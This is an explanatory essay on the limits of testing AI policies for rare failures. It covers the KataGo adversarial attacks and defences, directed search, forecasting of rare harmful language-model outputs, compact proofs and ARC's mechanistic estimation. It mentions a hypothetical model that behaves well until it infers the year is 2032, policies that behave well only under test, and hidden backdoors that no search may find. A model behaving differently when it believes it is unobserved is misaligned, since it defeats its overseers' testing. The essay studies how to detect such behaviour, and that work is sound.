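Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Testers with one copy would wait an average of over 1.1 million years to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

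Developers can record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs and then extend the curve, but this may not save them testing time. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. The fitted curve implies that the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs per second, the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

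They allow one exception, for a system that acts rarely but that testers can run quickly. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A policy in a fast simulator can have a similar advantage, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulator.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

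t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. Some faults are rare enough for this to matter. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

An observer who is confident in the system before testing it can be confident afterward, but then most of that confidence didn't come from the test. A good explanation of the policy might justify the initial confidence. So might the training method's record, although Littlewood and Strigini show that a short record is worth little. If a training method has produced ten safe policies out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that the next will be safe is 11/12, or about 92%. Combining a good record with a clean test gives more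 confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini don't think the improvement is dramatic.

Safety engineers have accepted much of this argument. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini, who co-wrote the 1993 paper, describes the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong".

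### An opponent that learns: KataGo

All of this assumes that the conditions don't adapt to the policy, but an opponent looking for weaknesses does. The best-documented example involves KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of the experiments. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

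KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits.

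An adversary trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but couldn't read the weights. Its own weights started out random, and it played early, weak versions of KataGo before later ones.

The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues added a rule about when KataGo may pass, and the patched program won all 1,000 games against this adversary. They then trained an adversary against the patched program, and it learned an entirely different strategy.

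The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program when the program played without search. It won 973 of 1,000 games against the original program using 4,096 visits per move. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. The adversary is not good at Go, and amateurs beat it. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

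The adversary wins by luring KataGo into building a ring of connected stones. In one game, KataGo had a large lead almost from the start. At move 20 the adversary began a small square of stones that looked dead, and from move 74 it used them to help encircle KataGo's ring around them. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move until move 189, but it didn't. In many games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before.

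A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. He could recognise and repeat the pattern, so the strategy was no longer unknown.

Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Ring-shaped groups are very uncommon in normal play. Suppose KataGo had played a million games against ordinary strong opponents without losing a ring in this way. The rule of three would correctly have put the rate of such losses below three in a million against opponents of that kind, even though the rate against the adversary was close to 100%.

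### Repairing the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began running about 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against the new network without search, and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits. By the rule of three, the adversary's true win rate at 1,600 visits was probably below 0.75%.

Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the repaired networks. It won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured rings, but *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that it now built them at the middle of one side instead of in a corner. The earlier bound was correct but applied to one fixed opponent. The retrained adversary did worse than the earlier one against the old network, winning 212 of 380 games, so testing every version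 with only the newest attack would have underestimated the old network's weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on more ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which a defender trained against the latest adversary, followed by a new adversary against the improved defender. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Newly trained adversaries beat all of them:

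| Defended program | Visits | Adversary's win rate | How it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | KataGo gave away two stones |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Ring |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Larger, oblong ring |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Long ring |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Ring around a very small group |
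| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Ring around small groups on a crowded board |

The attack in the first row was new. KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones and played as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbade the recapture. KataGo made this mistake although its network received information about which moves the rule forbids. A proof that KataGo no longer misjudged rings would not have ruled out this strategy.

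The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. But over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They also say that people find the variants about equally easy to defend against, whereas the program's defence against one variant doesn't carry over smoothly to the next.

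### Looking inside KataGo

Wu suggested that the original weakness may arise because the network adds up a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information can travel all the way around without the network detecting that it is back where it started. The network would then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the ring as much safer than it is.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in the network's activity. They made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken one. The change made almost no difference to the score or the best move, but several versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Two of the 256 channels in the network's 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions. The same two channels stood out when the researchers compared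 the original network with one trained on ring positions. As a check, they changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the two channels showed nothing unusual.

This is good evidence that these channels respond to rings, but it doesn't establish that they cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues point out that the networks had already begun to diverge in earlier layers. The evidence also doesn't confirm that the network counts liberties repeatedly. Finally, the comparison started from a weakness the adversary had already found, because nobody could have made pairs of ring positions before suspecting rings.

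The vision transformer tested Wu's related proposal that KataGo's type of network learns a local method of judging groups, which fails on large ones. If this were the whole cause, a network that can relate distant points directly might have avoided the problem, but it didn't. The partial explanation was still useful because it led to this experiment, even though the result counted against it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play, in which a program only plays an opponent with the same blind spots.

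### Searching for failures

The KataGo adversary is an example of directed search, in which testers use earlier results to choose the next test. Such methods can find failures that random runs would probably miss.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a program to predict which starting situations would make an agent fail. A good agent fails too rarely to provide many examples, so they trained the program on failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. In simulated driving and humanoid control, focusing tests on situations with high predicted risk found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

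Testers can still estimate the true failure rate if they correct for having chosen difficult cases. Suppose the cart's lamp is on in one real run in a million, and testers turn it on in half of their runs. Lamp-on runs are then 500,000 times as common in the tests as in reality, so testers divide the number of failures by 500,000. In 100 tests they would see about 50 failures, which gives an estimate of 50 / (100 × 500,000), or one in a million. With random testing, they would need about a million runs to see one failure.

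This correction works only if every situation that can cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the tests. If a predictor is trained only on failures that happened with the lamp off, nothing in its training data would point to turning the lamp on. Weaker versions of a policy can also have different faults from the final one. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on an early version of KataGo didn't work well against later ones, although training against early versions first did help the adversary learn.

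Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced it to test an aircraft collision avoidance system. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors or the movements of another aircraft. The program receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using improbable disturbances.

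If the cart's lamp flickers on with a probability of 1% at each step, independently of earlier steps, the most likely failure is that it is on for the first three steps, which has a probability of one in a million. A search program can find this failure quickly because it can learn that each step with the lamp on brings the cart closer to cell 0. But it can do this only if the testers have defined reaching cell 0 as a failure and included the lamp in the simulation.

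*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that steers an agent into unfamiliar states, returns control to its policy, and shows people what the agent does next. In a user study, this helped people judge agents on one of two tasks, which is modest evidence for the method. The approach suits unknown strategies because it doesn't require a definition of failure, so a viewer may notice a harm that nobody specified. As with the clips from HIGHLIGHTS, viewers learn nothing about states that the steering doesn't reach.

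### Forecasting rare behaviour

Extrapolation can sometimes warn of a failure that no test has produced. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, consider the probability that a language model responds to a query with a specified behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. One can calculate the probability of a specific response from the probabilities the model gives to each successive piece of it, even if the model would almost never produce that response.

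The highest such probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. As a simplified example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million, the worst of 1,000 has one in 100,000, and the worst of 10,000 has one in 10,000. If the trend continued, the worst of a million queries would have a probability of one in 100. Jones and colleagues report that they could forecast harmful behaviour in this way for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

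This is more promising than the extrapolation that Butler and Finelli rejected, because small probabilities provide information before any failure occurs, and developers can check forecasts against larger samples. But someone must still name the behaviour, and the real queries must resemble the tested ones closely enough for the trend to continue. If a policy changes abruptly when it meets a particular phrase, its responses to other queries may not reveal this. Estimating such probabilities from the network's structure might avoid this dependence on samples.

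### What a failed search shows

If a directed search finds nothing, the policy may be safe, or the search may have been too weak. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, for example, some adversaries did badly against the defenders they had trained against, which made those defenders look robust. But the last adversary beat every defender, even when the defenders searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues therefore concluded that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in poor strategies.

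The same thing happened with the final defender. Two new adversaries stopped improving and failed against it when it searched more deeply, but another won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. An examiner who had seen only the two failures might have wrongly concluded that deep search solved the problem.

A search like this has no equivalent of the rule of three, because each attempt depends on the ones before it and nobody knows how likely the method was to find a weakness that exists. Testers can learn something about that likelihood by planting faults and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 19 of 20, a later search that finds nothing is good evidence against faults of the planted kinds, but strategies that nobody thought to plant may be harder to find. Every efficient search may fail to find a deliberately hidden backdoor like those of Goldwasser and colleagues.

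### When an explanation guides the tests

An explanation can help testers by identifying something they hadn't thought to vary. If someone finds a part of the cart's network that responds to the lamp, a single run with the lamp on exposes the strategy. If Wu's account of how KataGo counts liberties is right, anyone who had discovered the counting method before 2022 could have asked what happens when the stones form a loop. The explanation wouldn't have to be complete, or even entirely correct, because the test would show whether the suspicion was justified.

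But an explanation can also lead testers to look for failures in the wrong place. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studies networks that learn to continue a board game from a list of moves. As with the chess concepts in AlphaZero, a probe can read the current board from a network's internal activity. This suggests that the network keeps track of the board and uses it to choose legal moves, so testers might expect sequences that confuse the probe to make the network play illegal moves.

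That attack was ineffective. For each network, the researchers compared the direction of change that most affected the probe with the direction that most affected the next move. The two were almost at right angles in all 24 networks, so a small change designed to confuse the probe would hardly affect the move. The researchers also looked at illegal moves that another attack had provoked. If a network had misread the board, its move should have been legal on the board that the probe read. Between 2% and 58% of the illegal moves were legal on that board, depending on the network, and the share was more than half in only two networks. The probe could read the board, but the networks evidently didn't choose their moves mainly from what it read.

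An explanation can do more than suggest tests if it reliably shows what the policy doesn't depend on. Suppose someone proves that the cart's cell and lamp alone determine its action. Twenty one-step tests, one for each state, would then show everything the policy can do. Three billion runs with the lamp off would still leave half the states untested.

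## Turning an explanation into a proof or an estimate

A computer could run those 20 tests of the cart, so no person would have to judge whether the explanation was good enough. In this strongest form of the proposal, a program takes a policy's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a number, such as a minimum accuracy or a probability of failure. Examiners don't have to read the explanation, but they have to specify what the number measures.

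The number can be a guaranteed bound or an estimate. A bound is more trustworthy, but researchers have obtained useful ones only for very small networks. Estimates might work for larger networks, but nobody has yet shown that they do when those networks are trained in the ordinary way.

### Compact proofs

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy on a finite list of inputs is to run it on all of them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) looks for proofs that take much less computation because they use an explanation of how the network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier, a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance.

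Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a particular calculation never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the network's weights are. The second is a record of a computer running that calculation on one network. The explanation guides the choice of calculation, and the calculation assumes the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is therefore low but still valid.

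Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Each network gives every number in the input a weight and passes on a weighted mixture. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, and the network outputs the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. For the input 30, 30, 30, 31, the 31 gets about 53% of the weight and the three 30s share the other 47%, so the network should answer 31.

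The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. The table shows four of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
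| The same, but bound related quantities separately | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because the output depends on a weighted mixture. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that the network must be right on the input 5, 20, 40, 12 if it is right on every simplified version of that input. A simplified version keeps the largest number and the last one, and fills the other places using at most one other number from the input, as in 5, 5, 40, 12 and 20, 20, 40, 12. The number of cases then grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the calculation shrinks by a factor of about four million.

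The third strategy relies on the finding that numbers well below the largest get very little weight. It assumes that the most harmful of them is present, rather than checking each one. The fourth shows how easily such a proof can lose accuracy. Two quantities in the calculation depend on the same input number, and bounding them separately allows that number to be 5 in one and 60 in the other. Interval arithmetic lost the connection between the two braking neurons in the same way. The third strategy avoids most of this loss by first separating out the part of one quantity that depends on the shared number.

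Proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter but gave weaker bounds, because the explanation assumes that the weight a number gets depends only on its size, which isn't quite true of the networks. In networks where this assumption was closer to the truth, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds. Even in the clearest case, how well the assumption fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation between networks, so the evidence is suggestive. Comparing bounds from proofs of the same length still offers a way to grade an explanation's faithfulness without asking anyone whether it seems convincing.

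### Errors that add up

The explanation leaves small remainders that look like noise. Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices that the network multiplies together. Each simplification had a small error, but a proof has to allow for the worst way the errors could combine. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guaranteed accuracy too low to be useful. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice.

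Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a rule for carrying an error bound from one layer to the next:

error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01, the bound on the total error is about 0.01 after one layer and 10 after ten. If the network's activations are around 1, a bound of 10 is too loose to rule anything out.

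In the same work, the researchers tried to remove another obstacle, the need to write each proof by hand. They showed how a computer could in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and it describes many layers of a network with a single list of features. When they applied the method to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, they got meaningful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model.

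Much of the error comes from features that interact. Several features can feed the same neuron, and the neuron's response to them together isn't the sum of its responses to each. The proof therefore follows only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the total on average. A training penalty on the others raised this to 80%, which makes the explanation easier to check but less accurate, since the crosscoder's reconstruction error grew by about 20%.

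*Interactions between crosscoder features* also mentions a 2025 study of networks trained on group operations, such as adding hours on a clock face. A more detailed explanation of those networks gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. This supports the main idea on a second type of task, although the networks are again very small.

### What an accuracy bound allows

A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% on the four-number task allows wrong answers on nearly 790,000 inputs. It doesn't limit what the network outputs on those inputs or identify them. Someone could train a network to output 0 whenever the input is 7, 7, 7, 50, and the bound would hardly change.

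If all 16.8 million inputs are equally likely, a lower bound on accuracy proves that every answer is right only if it exceeds 1 − 1/16,777,216, or about 99.999994%. Otherwise, the network could still get at least one input wrong. Running a perfect network on every input meets this standard, but the proofs that take less compute give bounds far below it.

Gross and colleagues point out that their proof template works for any formally defined score, not just accuracy. For the cart, the score could be 1 for a run that stays out of cell 0 and 0 for a run that enters it. But the bound would still be on the average score over some distribution of runs, so if the lamp is on in one run in a million, a guarantee of 99.999% doesn't exclude the lamp strategy. Hadad and colleagues' proofs about circuits cover much smaller input regions but allow no exceptions inside them.

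### Estimating without assuming that the unseen resembles the seen

Gross and colleagues suggest that accumulating errors might become manageable if researchers gave up worst-case guarantees and studied the typical case instead. ARC, which funded their project, has made this approach its main line of research. It wants to calculate mechanistic estimates, which are estimates of a network's behavior deduced from its weights and structure.

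ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its June 2026 article gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of a network. For example, a mechanistic estimate can't treat two neurons as usually active together just because they were active together in 100 samples.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that outputs numbers. Suppose a rough analysis of the network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. If there are a million possible inputs, a mechanistic estimate would be only 100 in a million, or 0.0001, because nothing known about the structure links the checked inputs to the others. If the network does always output 1, ARC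 believes there is a short explanation of why, and the estimate should change once someone supplies it.

This caution is attractive when a policy might behave well only during tests. The rule would prevent an examiner from concluding that the cart always goes right just because it did so in every test with the lamp off. But the estimate needs a starting assumption about the unseen inputs, and that assumption may be wrong.

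ARC's June article gives the example of estimating what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. One can start from 50%, check some of the numbers, and adjust the estimate only for those. This assumes that even and odd are equally common and that the result for one number isn't evidence about another. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption but not the second. ARC claims that whenever such an assumption fails, there is a structural reason that someone could find and add to the calculation.

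### The matching sampling principle

ARC measures its progress against random sampling. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, for every type of network, there is a mechanistic estimation method at least as good as sampling for the same amount of computing. The method receives the network's weights, an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves, and a tolerance ε. It may run for about as long as it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, and its error must satisfy

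(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output.

The right-hand side is the squared error expected from 1/ε² random samples. An explanation could meet this requirement trivially by stating the answer. The full version therefore requires answers that are accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't list all the answers.

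Matching the accuracy of sampling isn't enough to find rare catastrophes. Suppose a policy fails on one input in a billion and the method may use as much computing as a million runs. The variance is then about one in a billion, so the principle permits an error of about √(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁹), or 3 in 100 million, which is 30 times the failure rate. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network will do much better on trained ones, because they contain more structure to exploit.

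*Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how large the gain could be. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. Someone who knows from the structure that the conditions are independent can multiply the probabilities and get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities takes roughly three million samples, while estimating the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions aren't independent, the product can be badly wrong. If all three hold exactly when the cart's lamp is on, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

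ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations, which might be as large and unreadable as the network itself. Their purpose is to help a program calculate. In ARC's preferred version, a second program produces the explanation from the training process, and the estimation program has to use it without checking it. ARC also considers a version with checkable explanations, but would then let the estimation program take longer by a factor equal to the size of the network. For a network with a million parameters, a calculation that took one second could then take more than eleven days.

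If nobody can check the explanation behind a certificate, the examiners' confidence in the certificate has to come from evidence that the method works on average over many training runs.

### A network with ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, presents a collection of tiny networks as test cases for full explanation. It works through one with 10 parameters and two neurons. The network reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and outputs the position of the smaller one. When both numbers are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, it makes about one mistake in 13,000.

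One could build a perfect network of this kind by hand. After it had read both numbers, its neurons would hold

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₀)

h₂ = max(0, x₀ − x₁).

Exactly one neuron is active unless the numbers are equal, and which one it is gives the answer. The trained network has a similar design with less tidy weights. When x₀ is positive, and after a harmless rescaling, its neurons hold

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − p x₀)

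h₂ = max(0, r x₀ − x₁),

where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. The output depends on the sign of D = d h₂ − c h₁, where c and d are positive. If D is negative, the network picks x₀ as the smaller number, and if D is positive, it picks x₁. There are three regions to check:

1. If x₁ is greater than r x₀, only h₁ is active, so D is negative. The network picks x₀, which is right because x₁ is larger.
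2. If x₁ is less than p x₀, only h₂ is active, so D is positive. The network picks x₁, which is also right.
3. In between, both neurons are active, and D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ = cp + dr and a₁ = c + d. This gives the right answer everywhere in the region only if a₀ and a₁ are equal. In the trained network, they differ by about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

Negative values of x₀ give three more regions that work in the same way, so six regions cover all inputs.

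To calculate the error rate, plot x₀ and x₁ as the coordinates of a point. The correct boundary between the two answers is the line x₁ = x₀. The network's boundary is a line through the same origin, with a slope that differs by about 1/2,048. At this slope, the angle between the two lines is half the difference, or about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong only in the two thin wedges between the lines, one on each side of the origin, and their angles add up to 1/2,048. Points fall in every direction equally often, and a full circle is 2π radians, so

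error rate ≈ 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000.

The calculated error rate agrees with the one ARC measured. The calculation takes a handful of steps, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for the same accuracy. It also shows where every mistake is, so for this network an explanation can rule out unknown behaviour across all possible inputs.

### Surprise accounting

Neel Nanda asked how researchers would know whether they had understood enough of a model. ARC's answer is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. Correctly predicting a fair coin flip counts as one bit of surprise, and a coincidence with a one in 2¹¹ chance counts as 11 bits. The total adds the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on to any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation.

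For the 10-parameter network, the first part consists of

- 14 bits for the signs of the 10 parameters and the sizes of 4 of them, relative to 1
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one active neuron
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

The second part is close to zero because the calculation is almost exact, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select its weights. It thinks 40 is plausibly within that limit, since training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal.

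The test penalises explanations that merely list what happens. The number of linear regions in a network can grow exponentially with depth, so an explanation that checked each region would soon need more bits than the weights contain.

The accounting concerns only one chosen quantity, here accuracy, which limits its use for safety. A strategy that appears on one input in a billion barely affects accuracy, so an explanation could miss that strategy and still leave almost no surprise about accuracy. The explanation of the 10-parameter network covers everything because ARC checked all six regions, not because it passed the test.

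### From 32 parameters to 432

The largest network in *AlgZoo* that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries among the network's regions to avoid checking each one separately, and its estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that its understanding is complete for this network than for the smaller one.

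The next network they studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and it finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. One neuron approximately stores the largest number read before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Three more help to calculate maxima that leave out one number. These are useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest.

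ARC used this idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that the researchers couldn't explain, and they had no good way to handle the errors in their approximations. They could say a lot about how the trained network works but couldn't deduce its accuracy. They would regard an estimate that matched sampling for this network as a major research breakthrough.

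A commenter on *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post by ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, claims to have solved the 432-parameter network. According to a summary written by a language model, the commenter's program deduced an accuracy of 0.953019 from the weights, which matches the sampled figure to all six decimal places. The program isn't public, and the match is a reason for doubt. Sampling would take about 45 billion runs to reach a typical error of one in a million, so both figures may have come from the same samples.

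Christiano wrote in the same discussion that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. His assessment is more pessimistic than ARC's account of its 10-parameter and 32-parameter networks, perhaps because he is judging methods that could scale to much larger networks rather than analysis by hand.

### Estimating rare events

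Low-probability estimation, the application that matters most here, means estimating the chance of a specified event that is too rare to appear in tests. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates in the documents they show it, but an intelligent model might notice other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president.

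Hilton proposes that examiners randomise the details they are unsure about, so that at least a few of the resulting documents would convince the model. A good estimator would then find from the model's structure that the bad outcome has a small but real probability, even if no sampled document produced it, so the examiners wouldn't need to find an input that triggers the behaviour. For the cart, they would have to vary the lamp, but they wouldn't have to know what it does.

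ARC tested several estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers and roughly a million parameters. The inputs were random sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The "catastrophe" was that the model rated one particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. ARC chose tokens for which this happened at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and checked the true rates with a billion runs. Each method was limited to the computing needed for about 100,000 runs.

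The best method that used the model's internal activity split each output into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and recombined parts from different runs. With 100,000 runs, this gives 10 billion artificial outputs, and a sorting technique makes it unnecessary to examine each one. The method clearly beat plain sampling, but the most successful methods were forms of importance sampling, which test likely failures more often and then correct for the extra testing.

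So methods that look inside the model haven't yet shown an advantage over well-designed testing. Hilton acknowledged that the recombination method used only the last layer and said ARC hoped to use the earlier layers too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a full explanation could achieve.

### Random networks

ARC's strongest result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple layered network, without running any inputs through it. The network's weights are random, and its inputs are drawn from a bell curve.

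The average output of a single neuron can be calculated without sampling. If the neuron outputs max(0, input) and its input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 340,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.001. For a whole network, Wu and colleagues calculate approximate statistics of each layer's activity from those of the layer before. They start with averages, variances and correlations between pairs of neurons, and can add correlations among three or more neurons for greater accuracy.

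They prove that for a network with n neurons per layer, their best method can reach a given accuracy about n times as fast as sampling. The proof assumes that n is large, the number of layers is fixed, the required accuracy is high enough and each neuron applies a polynomial. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the events became rarer, which is encouraging for estimating low probabilities.

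Training is likely to break the method, because the method ignores complicated correlations that are small in random networks, and a trained network may depend on them. *Competing with sampling* says that ARC doesn't expect the method to work even for a network with one hidden layer in which only the final weights have been trained. ARC has partly developed a different method for that case.

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center also launched a contest to improve on its estimates for random networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). One contestant, skye_nygaard (2026), reported a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*. The entry ran every network on the same fixed set of evenly spread inputs, which shows that a method can beat random sampling without explaining anything about the particular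 network.

### Criticism from inside and outside ARC

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, makes a more fundamental criticism in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A program that searches for explanations has limited computing power and must choose which parts of a network's behaviour to use it on. Matolcsi calls this problem capacity allocation. He thinks that explaining anything interesting depends on solving it, but that the problem seems extremely hard and nobody knows how to solve it.

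The difficulty is especially serious for unknown strategies. A search that prioritises whatever contributes most to ordinary performance will probably reach rare strategies last, while prioritising dangerous behaviour requires someone to specify which behaviour is dangerous.

Matolcsi's post also discusses facts about the world that a model has memorised, which may have no deeper explanation. According to a reply in the discussion, purely computational networks now form a clean subproblem, because researchers who fail to explain them can't blame memorised facts. The AlgZoo networks are a good example. Studying such networks makes failure easier to recognise but doesn't solve capacity allocation.

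Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* objects that a network's weights determine what it computes, but not which consequences matter to people. This is correct, and ARC largely accepts it, since its plan needs a separate function that scores outcomes. In the discussion, Christiano said that an explanation could help answer a precise question. For example, the estimated chance of a chess program winning would fall in games where it wasn't trying, even though the explanation would never include the statement that it "isn't trying". Similarly, examiners could ask how likely it is that an investigation of an incident would find something terribly wrong.

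That question covers strategies that nobody has described, so it is a promising way to specify harm. Christiano acknowledges that it fails if the investigators would be fooled. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He thinks good explanations very likely exist for everything a network does, but that finding them is probably not practical. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

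### The distance to a policy in a closed loop

A mistake in the explanation makes the bound looser in a compact proof, but in an estimate, an overlooked connection can make a dangerous policy look safe, as with the three conditions that all depend on the lamp. ARC also wants developers to train policies to reduce the estimated risk. Training could then favour weights for which the estimate is too low, so the method has to be accurate on networks selected in this way, not only on typical ones.

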